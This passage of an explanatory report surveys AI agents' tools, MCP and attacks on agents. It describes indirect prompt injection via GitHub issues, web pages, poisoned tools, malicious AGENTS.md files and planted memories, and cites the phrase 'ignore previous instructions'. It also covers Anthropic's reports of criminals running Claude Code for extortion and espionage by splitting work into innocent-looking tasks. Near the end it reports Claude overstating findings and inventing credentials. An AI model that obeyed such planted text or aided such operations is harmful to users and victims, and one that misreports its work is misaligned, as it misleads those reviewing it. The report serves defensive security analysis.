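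The protocol became stricter in other respects. Servers can now prompt a user for input only while handling a request that the user or their agent started. Clients must check the identity of the token-issuing server when the server provides it. The revision begins to phase out the registration method that South criticised, which lets any client sign itself up. In the preferred replacement, a client identifies itself with a web address that hosts a description of it. This links the client to whoever controls that address, though not necessarily to a known person or company. The old method will keep working for now, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

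### What 177,436 public tools can do

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute used MCP's public servers to measure agents' *action space*, the set of things an agent can do in the world. An agent's action space depends on its tools and is separate from its autonomy. For example, an agent that can transfer money but must ask before every payment has a large action space and little autonomy. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

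Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not working servers or did not clearly define their tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified each tool by its effect and each server by the range of places it could reach. These are some of Stein's examples:

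| | Perception: reads data | Reasoning: analyses it | Action: changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

The model also matched tools to a US government list of work tasks and occupations. To estimate the stakes, Stein used a survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation.

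Human experts who checked samples of the results agreed with the model on 81% of tools when judging whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, but on only 72% of servers when judging whether a server's purpose was narrow or general. Agreement about the servers scored 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the findings about general-purpose tools are less certain.

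| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of use | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of use on companies' official servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of use | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Stein measured use by downloads, which could be matched to 3,854 of the servers. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance accounted for 18% of published tools but only 5% of server downloads. About half of the downloads whose location Stein could trace came from the United States, though the data came from a package registry with mostly Western users.

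The rise in action tools came first from tools for particular programs and then from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers, so their share of use grew because people increasingly chose to download them. Of the general-purpose downloads, 94% involved tools that could act, while 95% of the downloads of perception tools were for narrow ones. Agents were therefore gaining the ability to act mainly through tools with few built-in limits.

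Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict. In high-stakes occupations, tools usually handled the lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

The figure for AI help counts servers with a labelled trace of AI use from their first month of development, such as a coding agent's name on a code change. Claude Code accounted for 69% of these servers. Stein thinks the method misses a good deal of AI help because many developers leave no label. But a single trace is enough to count, so the 62% includes servers that people mostly wrote themselves.

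### Downloads are not calls

Stein's download data count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installs a server with 20 action tools and five reading tools, then uses it once to read a page, the method records 20 uses of action tools and five of perception tools. The 65% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents' calls that change something. Among all published tools, only 36% were action tools and 51% were perception tools.

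The data also exclude remote servers that need no installation, copies that companies keep internally, and connectors built into chat assistants. They probably overrepresent programmers who are experimenting. On Smithery, which also recorded the use of remote servers, IT tools made up about 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads.

The study does not include private tools. A company's internal tools may do more consequential work than anything on GitHub, and criminals have good reason not to publish theirs. Excluding projects without a GitHub star would also remove some obscure public tools. The study is a good guide to what ordinary developers were adopting, and it gives a minimum estimate of what agents could do.

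### Controlling a browser or a computer

Suppose Ana's dentist takes bookings only through a website, with no API for a calendar tool to call. An agent with a browser tool can still make the appointment. The tool gives the model a screenshot of the page, or a text list of its links, buttons and fields, and the model replies with an action such as clicking a button or typing a date. Software carries out the action and returns the new state of the page. Computer control extends the same loop to any program a person can operate with a screen, mouse and keyboard.

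WebGPT had browsed like this in 2021, but it could not fill in forms. Modern tools can, and so can reach almost any service that people use online. The cost is reliability, because one API call may become a dozen clicks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed with the single call 99% of the time, but with 12 clicks only

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

Browser control also bypasses the limits on OAuth tokens. An agent using a browser where Ana is logged in can do whatever her account allows, and its activity may look like an ordinary visit from Ana to the website.

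For the same reason, a spammer who is cut off from a company's API can still reach its website. There, the company has to rely on defences built for people and simpler bots, such as CAPTCHAs and limits on how fast an account can act. One of Stein's categories of action tools covers logging in, solving CAPTCHAs and using digital wallets.

General-purpose tools are harder to govern than narrow ones. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, so a host can block it. A browser tool might download a file the user needs or malware, and the user can only tell by examining each use. Removing one tool may also leave other routes to the same service. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token.

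### Personal agents

In September 2026 two companies released agents of this kind to the general public. Meta was first, launching Muse for adults in the United States. Muse takes a request, such as sending an email or finding a bargain, makes its own plan and carries it out once the user authorises it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). It runs in a private virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from others, and a second agent called Sentinel is meant to stop it from doing anything the user has not approved. Muse can also make payments through other apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hopes to bring such assistants to the billions of people who use Meta's services.

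OpenAI's Dots, released later the same month, take on ongoing responsibilities. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user recently bought now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

At first, using Dots with a personal account required ChatGPT's Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and the agents are now on by default for large organisations with an Enterprise plan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the agents can sign in to websites using passwords stored in a password manager. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers can also approve purchases that the agents make through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to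 ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

These agents can work without a new request each time, which raises the ratio of agent hours to human minutes. If Ana spends two minutes asking an agent to watch for cheaper internet service, and it works for five minutes a day over 30 days, it does 2.5 hours of work, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio for her request to arrange a meeting with Ben was less than 0.01.

As with ChatGPT's 2023 plugins, users cannot remove the approval steps, so someone who wanted to defraud thousands of people would do better with their own agent loop. Personal agents are more attractive to an attacker who wants to hijack one, because a single agent may have access to a person's email, passwords and means of payment. Requiring approval for purchases protects the user's money but does not by itself stop the agent from revealing what it has read.

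OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, which could make it easier for other people to tell that a message came from an agent. A website gets no similar sign when a dot signs in with its user's password.

### Who gains from a common protocol

A common protocol saves one person building one agent an even larger share of the connector work than it saves the industry as a whole. Without a protocol, connecting the agent to 500 services takes 500 connectors. If other people have already published 500 MCP servers, the builder only needs software that can connect to them. As with LangChain, the builder can also replace the model and keep all the tools.

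Malicious builders have taken advantage of the openness of such systems. The operators of GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign, used MCP to connect Claude to hacking tools. This openness also helps attackers target other people's agents, for example with poisoned tools or malicious add-ons in the skills market of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

It is less clear how much MCP adds to what a determined attacker could already do. The agent that Fang and colleagues tested on published vulnerabilities in 2024 needed 91 lines of code and no shared protocol. MCP saves little work for an operator who needs three tools, but a great deal for one who needs dozens of services. Coding agents are also making connectors easier to write, so ready-made ones may become less useful to honest and dishonest builders alike.

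A common protocol can also create a common place to set rules. Since July 2026, a company has been able to put a gateway between its agents and their tools and block particular tools by name, without reading the contents of each message. Service providers can set rules on the servers they run. A payment company, for example, can refuse suspicious transfers whichever model requested them. In Stein's data, official servers from registered companies accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads.

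A gateway protects a company against the hijacking of its agents, but a malicious operator will not install one. Microsoft's official Playwright server controls a browser that can visit websites Microsoft does not own. If a company's official server refuses a request, an agent with a browser may be able to try the company's website instead.

A common protocol also makes agents easier to measure. As part of a trial with British financial authorities, Stein counted public servers with tools for making payments and found that the number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase of about 34-fold is close to the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds, so it does not show that developers were turning towards payments in particular. The trial did alert regulators to a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, where transactions are harder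 to reverse. Stein proposes using the same method to watch for widespread use of tools that make crime easier, such as those for guessing passwords, but warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

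## 2023 to 2026: turning other people's agents against them

Ana uses her assistant because it can read her mail and act with her credentials. Those abilities also make it useful to any stranger who can get the model to read their text.

### Instructions from a stranger

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user, typing new instructions to override a chatbot's standing ones. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the text came from someone other than the user, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4.

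Microsoft's Edge browser could let Bing Chat read the page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see it. An attacker could also send the text by email or trick someone into pasting it. Often the attacker only had to state a goal, and the model could work out the details.

The paper described fraud, data theft, and instructions that copy themselves into an agent's memory and return in later sessions. It also described messages that spread like a computer worm when an email assistant reads them and forwards them to new victims. The evidence was qualitative, so it showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

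Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers often confuse it with jailbreaking. Those who do may dismiss prompt injection as the model company's problem, even though it puts their own users at risk.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

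The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and being unable to specify which one it was using. His remedy was a *capability*, which joins the name of a file to the permission to use it. A customer who could not open the billing file would have had no such capability to give the compiler.

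An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding Ana's credentials is in a similar position, but Hardy's remedy is harder to apply because a prompt mixes instructions and data, as NVIDIA's team noted about LangChain. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A model has no such division between commands and data, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully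 solve the problem. He advises them to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent has.

According to Siu and colleagues, a full solution would need a function that identifies the input whose instructions led to a given action. They present this as a theoretical requirement because developers would have to infer which input was responsible from the workings of a neural network.

Ignoring every instruction in outside content would not work either. If Ana asks her agent to set up a router using the manufacturer's guide, the agent has to follow the guide's instructions. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as occurring when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

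### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. His examples include a 2025 attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which met all three. On GitHub, anyone can file an *issue* to report a problem with a public project, but only people with permission can access private projects.

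| Step | What moves | Who has permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger files an issue containing instructions for an agent | Anyone |
| 2 | The developer asks an agent to review the issues, and the stranger's text enters the prompt | The developer, through the agent |
| 3 | The agent follows the text and reads a private project, whose contents also enter the prompt | The developer, through the agent |
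| 4 | The agent proposes a change to the public project and includes the private contents in it | The developer, through the agent |
| 5 | The stranger reads the proposed change | Anyone |

GitHub receives only valid requests. The theft depends on the order of the steps and the source of the instructions, and GitHub cannot determine either from a single request. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent the theft. For example, if the agent's credential covered only the public project, the agent could not read anything private at step 3.

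An agent can pass data to an attacker in ways that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the data or offering the user a link to click. In another case that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a technical guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials from the user's files and sent them out through its browser.

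Willison's 2025 article lists 17 affected products and features, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. They cannot block that route for someone who installs a mail tool from one developer and a browser tool from another.

The three abilities test only for the risk of data theft. An agent without access to private data can still delete files, buy things or install malware if it reads hostile text and has the tools to do so.

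### Poisoned tools and tools that change

A tool's description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, as when a 2023 ChatGPT plugin made the model answer an Urdu question in English. Doing this deliberately is called *tool poisoning*. According to the news site VentureBeat, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a malicious MCP server could steer an agent that used none of its tools. Asking the user to approve each call offers little protection, because the harmful text enters the prompt before the first approval request. Researchers at Queen's University found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers.

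A tool can also change after a user has approved it. Developers used the package `postmark-mcp` to let agents send email. In version 1.0.16, someone added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. Koi Security, the company that discovered this, warned that the copied emails could include invoices and password resets. The agents were sending emails that their users wanted, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have leaked them.

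OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, has a public market for *skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a kind of job. An attacker can therefore put harmful text, harmful code or both in one download. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in the market and identified 341 (12%) as malicious. Most of these disguised malware as software the user had to install before the skill would work.

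### Instructions that persist

Coding agents look for instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start. A typical file explains how to test a project's code. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder.

*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it listed a malicious package, `function-color`, to install before starting the user's task. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The company could not determine how the file had arrived, but showed that a website can save such a file to a visitor's computer without a click.

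In Forever Security's own tests, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that similar files hijacked Claude Code too. The attack works only if the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder, but this seems to be common. About half of the company's customers had done so, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. The real attack has been found on only one machine, and the 90% figure needs independent confirmation because Forever Security sells protection against such attacks.

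An agent's memory can also preserve a hostile instruction. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed instructions such as "always use Tool X" in agents' memories, cleared the conversation and gave the agents ordinary tasks. They paired safe and risky versions of tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another framework. The agents chose the risky tool in at least 97% of tasks, compared with none when the memory was empty or harmless. Instructions to carry out steps in the wrong order succeeded less often, in 53% to 69% of tasks.

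The experiment measured which tools GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. It did not measure harm, but it shows why a hijacking may continue after the conversation ends.

### Bugs in 343 tools

A hijacked agent can do more damage when its tools fail to enforce their own limits. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (October 2026) looked for such failures by *fuzzing*, or running software on large numbers of strange or hostile inputs.

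Ordinary fuzzers mainly look for crashes, so they can miss a tool that is supposed to read files in one folder but opens a password file elsewhere without crashing. The researchers' program, ToFu, uses a language model to read each tool's description and select suitable security checks. It then runs the tool and applies fixed rules to detect violations, so the language model does not decide what counts as a bug.

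ToFu produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand and removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, which left these 253:

| What the tool did wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Returned hostile text unchanged | 115 |
| Reached files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Let an outsider insert text into its logs | 58 |
| Contacted network addresses it should have refused | 7 |
| Exposed data | 5 |
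| Ran an attacker's commands on the computer | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

The bugs affected 343 tools on 118 of the 273 MCP servers tested. That is about 10% of the 3,405 tools on those servers. The rate among working tools is probably well above that, because only about 1,500 tools ran during a typical full test, and 343 is about 23% of 1,500.

Hostile text in an output or a log accounted for 68% of the bugs, and it does harm only if other software or a person acts on it. The 64 file bugs are more worrying because they could expose private data directly.

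Ananto and colleagues gave hostile inputs straight to the tools, whereas an attacker would first have to get a model to write them. The researchers found one way to do this, which is to get the model to repeat text in the format of a tool call. The orchestration software may then run that text as a real call. They reproduced this in six frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

The sample also underrepresents tools that need an account. The researchers had not connected a Google account, so only one tool on a Google Workspace server worked. Tools like these often give access to the private data that an attacker would want most.

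Larger surveys can be less reliable. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* surveyed 19,000 MCP servers. Its AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The team then gave 2,287 of these to a different model, which accepted only 438 (19%), and people still had to check those by hand.

### Four frameworks under attack

In November 2026, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, published 12 experiments on agents built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. These are some of the results:

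| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Put a hostile instruction in a document, in four different wordings | Three wordings failed everywhere. The fourth got every agent except AutoGen's to open a secret file, but none revealed its contents |
| Combine permitted tools to reach a secret file | Succeeded in all four |
| Swap a file after the agent has checked it but before it reads it | Succeeded in all four |
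| Request a file outside the permitted folder | Blocked in all four |
| Pass an encoded instruction from a restricted component to one with more power | Succeeded in three, and partly in LangChain |
| Plant a false claim in the conversation | Agents repeated it in 67% to 93% of answers |

The attack worked when it presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, but a blunt order to ignore previous instructions failed. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would therefore miss the more effective version.

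Two further experiments compared agents with and without an added check. In one, an attacker's request passed from one agent to another that was allowed to read private files. In the other, an attacker posed as a trusted reviewer and claimed to have approved an action. Both attacks succeeded in all four frameworks when nothing verified the attacker's authority, and both failed in all four when separate code verified it. The model was the same each time, so the added checks were what stopped the attacks.

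The experiments do not show which framework is safest. Lazer and colleagues wrote some of the protections themselves, and other developers may leave them out. OpenClaw's agent repeated the false claim least often, but it was also the least accurate when nobody had planted a false claim, at 61% compared with 88% to 91% for the others. A newer model might resist some of these attacks, but it would not fix a program that checks one file and then opens another.

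### Does risk grow faster than the number of tools?

Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security software, put the risk at 9% for one MCP server, 36% for two, and 92% for ten. VentureBeat reported the last figure as a "92% probability of exploitation".

Pynt examined 281 popular MCP set-ups and found that 13% accepted content from untrusted sources and 72% could do something sensitive, such as running code or changing files. It classed the 9% with both traits as high risk. Pynt did not measure how often attacks happen. *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Pynt did not disclose how it calculated the figures for several servers.

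If each server independently had a 9% chance of being high risk, the chance of at least one among ten would be

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

This calculation gives too low a result, because the two traits can come from different servers. A server that only reads email and another that only runs code may each be safe alone, but an agent connected to both can read a hostile email and run code in response. Pynt reports exploiting this combination in a real set-up.

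Suppose someone chooses *n* servers at random from a population with Pynt's rates. The agent avoids the dangerous combination if no server accepts untrusted content, which has probability 0.87ⁿ, or if no server can do anything sensitive, which has probability 0.28ⁿ. These overlap when every server has neither trait, with probability 0.24ⁿ. The chance of a dangerous combination is therefore

1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

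| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Traits can come from different servers | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Pynt's figures for three or more servers are close to what would result if each server independently carried a 22% risk. The 22% equals the sum of 13% and 9%, and adding those two figures would count servers with both traits twice. The match may be a coincidence, and outsiders cannot tell without Pynt's formula.

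The calculation with traits on different servers partly supports the claim that risk grows faster than the number of tools. With three servers, the chance of a dangerous combination is 3.7 times as high as with one. With ten, it is only about eight times as high, because the chance levels off as it approaches 100%. VentureBeat is therefore wrong to describe the risk as compounding exponentially.

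People also choose tools for a purpose, not at random, so the number of servers matters less than what they do. A single browser tool can both read hostile pages and send data out, while ten tools that only do arithmetic would add very little risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that flaws in an MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, became much more dangerous alongside a server for reading and writing files. With both, an attacker could run commands on the computer.

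For a dangerous combination to lead to a successful attack, someone has to plant hostile text, the model has to follow it, and any checks have to fail. Pynt's 92% figure does not account for how likely these steps are.

### A flaw in MCP or careless deployment?

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that Anthropic's MCP software kits run this command before checking that it starts a genuine MCP server. Anyone who can change the setting can therefore run a command of their choice, even if the connection to the supposed server then fails. Anthropic confirmed the behaviour but said it was expected.

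Anthropic's position makes sense for one person's computer. The host has to start a program before the program can identify itself, and someone who can already edit Ana's settings can probably run programs on her computer in other ways.

The risk is greater if an application lets outsiders supply the settings, for example through a form on a shared website, or if a hijacked agent can edit its own settings file. Anyone who can fill in the form can then run commands on the machine. If the behaviour is expected, the application's developer is at fault for letting untrusted text reach the setting.

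The case for calling it a protocol flaw is that many developers build on the same few kits, so a safer default, such as a list of permitted programs, would protect applications whose developers had never considered the problem. LangChain similarly changed a default that had exposed secrets after its December 2025 flaw.

A developer who lets strangers write the command has deployed the software carelessly, but a shared toolkit that makes this mistake easy also has a design weakness.

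### One text, many agents

An attacker who runs their own agent pays for every target, about four cents an email in the 2024 phishing study. Planting text for other people's agents to read costs the same whether ten agents read it or ten thousand, because the victims pay to run them. The attacker also spends no time supervising those agents.

The expected number of hijacked agents is the number that read the text, multiplied by the share that have the necessary tools and the share of those that follow it. If 50,000 agents read a page, 10% have suitable tools and 2% of those obey, the attacker gets

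50,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 100

A defence that reduces obedience from 20% to 2% would prevent 900 of the 1,000 hijackings in this example, leaving 100. This is one reason a low failure rate is more reassuring to an individual user than to a company with millions of users.

*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes a harmless example of this reach. NetworkManager, a Linux networking project, added a line to its AGENTS.md file asking any AI agent to include the rare word "biblioklept" in its messages to the project. Automated checks search for the word to identify messages written by AI. This one line can affect contributors' agents from many companies, as long as those agents read the file.

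The worm that Greshake and colleagues described could spread by email to people who never visited the same page. Suppose that each hijacked agent emails 50 people, that 10% of them have an agent that reads their mail, and that 10% of those agents obey. Each hijacking then leads to an average of 50 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.5 more, and the worm dies out. If 40% of people had such agents and the share that obeyed stayed at 10%, the average would be 2 and the worm would spread.

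Planted text also has disadvantages for the attacker. It has to work on agents with different models, tools and settings, and the attacker may not find out why an attempt failed. If many copies are identical, a defender who finds one can search for the rest. A company that runs an assistant centrally can also block the route by which stolen data leaves for all its users at once, as companies did in most of Willison's examples.

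### What has happened outside laboratories

Most public evidence of hijacking comes from researchers attacking systems to expose weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams demonstrated different attacks on real agent products within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

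The clearest real attacks have involved malicious packages. Someone published a version of `postmark-mcp` that copied people's email, and OpenClaw's market contained skills that installed malware. Criminals used similar methods against software users long before agents existed, but agents give the malicious code access to more accounts.

Planted instructions have also appeared outside laboratories, but the evidence is more limited. Forever Security caught a malicious AGENTS.md file before its package could run. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) cites a report from the security company JFrog of 42 code repositories containing malicious AGENTS.md files. This shows that attackers are trying the method on more than one target, but not how many agents followed the instructions.

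Successful hijackings may be undercounted, because a hijacked agent's requests can look like its owner's. The damage may also come later. David C points out that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases that their developers had not protected. He warns that prompt injection could follow the same course if companies build models into most of their applications without designing for that risk.

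## 2025: the first documented operations run largely by agents

In 2025 Anthropic reported two operations in which attackers ran its coding agent, Claude Code, themselves instead of hijacking agents that other people had set up. The attackers chose their own tools and targets. In the first operation, a person directed the agent throughout. In the second, people mostly reviewed its results and decided whether it should continue.

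### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the campaign, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

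The agent searched the internet for vulnerable systems, worked inside victims' networks during the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also studied each victim's finances to suggest a ransom amount and wrote a matching ransom note. The criminal gave it a file of preferred methods, which it loaded in every session, but let it make many decisions about how to enter a network and what to take. Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent could have the impact of a criminal team.

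Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" in this case. Both statements can be true because an agent can do the work at every stage while a person tells it what to do next. But Anthropic did not report how many hours the person or the agent worked, so outsiders cannot calculate how much supervision the campaign took. It also did not say whether any victim paid.

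### GTG-1002: about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a second operation, which it disclosed on 13 November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded, up to four according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025).

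The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. MCP servers connected the model to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them open source, and let it run commands on a remote machine, control a browser and analyse code. An orchestration layer divided each operation into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to sub-agents.

The same layer kept a record of each operation, decided when to move to the next phase and combined results from separate sessions. An operation could therefore continue for days without anyone having to reconstruct earlier steps, and one operator could hand it over to another. LangGraph's saved state does a similar job for legitimate developers.

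| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move from testing to attack |
| Moving through a network | Collected credentials and worked out what they opened | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
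| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved what to remove |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Used the records to plan and hand over work |

In its shorter web article of the same title, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed a person at perhaps four to six critical decision points.

### 80 to 90% of what?

The most widely repeated figure from the report is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That leaves 10 to 20% for people, a ratio of between

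80 ÷ 20 = 4

and

90 ÷ 10 = 9

or 4:1 to 9:1. The report also includes two worked examples that give time ranges for the agent and the person. They produce much higher ratios.

| Example | Agent's time | Person's time | Full range of ratios | Short with short, long with long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6:1 to 120:1 | 24:1 to 30:1 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6:1 to 72:1 | 18:1 to 24:1 |

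The first example's full range is from 6 (one agent hour and ten human minutes, or 60 ÷ 10) to 120 (four agent hours and two human minutes, or 240 ÷ 2). Both extremes are unlikely if longer jobs produce more for a person to review. The narrower ranges in the last column come from pairing the shortest agent time with the shortest human time, and the longest with the longest. In agent hours per human minute, the first example's full range is 0.1 to 2, compared with less than 0.01 for Ana's meeting request.

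The percentages measure the agent's share of the tasks, which can differ from its share of the working time because an approval counts as one task but takes very little time. Suppose an agent does 34 of an operation's 40 tasks and a person does the other six. The agent has done 85% of the tasks, a ratio of about 6:1. If each of its tasks takes 15 minutes and each of the person's takes three, the agent works for 510 minutes and the person for 18, a ratio of about 28:1.

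It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a share of. The full report applies it to "tactical operations" and "tactical work", but puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". The web article applies it to the whole campaign. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, applied it both to the campaign's tasks and to the work that had previously required humans, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Tasks, effort and human labour saved could each give a different percentage.

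Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands per second" in its web article and corrected the error the next day. The pace shows that software was sending the requests, since nobody could type them that quickly. Anthropic says in its report that the pace also proves the model was working autonomously, but it is weaker evidence of that, because thirty agents that each sent a request every ten seconds would produce three per second, whoever was making the decisions.

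The report's other, more informative evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining it to a person. This is consistent with high autonomy but does not establish a specific percentage.

### How many targets one person could supervise

If an agent works for *a* minutes and then waits while a person spends *h* minutes reviewing the results, the number of agents one person can keep busy is at most

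N = 1 + a/h

The first example's full range gives 7 to 121 agents per supervisor. The narrower range gives 25 to 31, close to the number of organisations that GTG-1002 targeted. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the supervisor does nothing else and that no two agents need attention at once. Klein said the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so an agent that finished at night would also have to wait until morning.

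The decision points give another way to estimate the supervision. Suppose that each of the 30 targets needed four to six decisions, and that each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, as in the two examples. The shortest total is

30 × 4 × 2 = 240 minutes, or 4 hours

and the longest is

30 × 6 × 20 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours

Even 60 hours would fit into seven of the operators' nine-hour days. Most of the attempts failed and probably needed fewer decisions. One person could therefore have approved the whole campaign, although the calculation does not show that only one person did.

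Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. This 10:1 labour ratio differs from the time ratios because an hour of an agent's work need not equal an hour of a person's. An agent may scan a network much faster than a specialist but then waste an hour on a false lead.

These figures exclude the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called that the hardest part of the system and said people had to do it.

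### Invented credentials and human approval

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the model would exaggerate its access, "and that's what required the human review".

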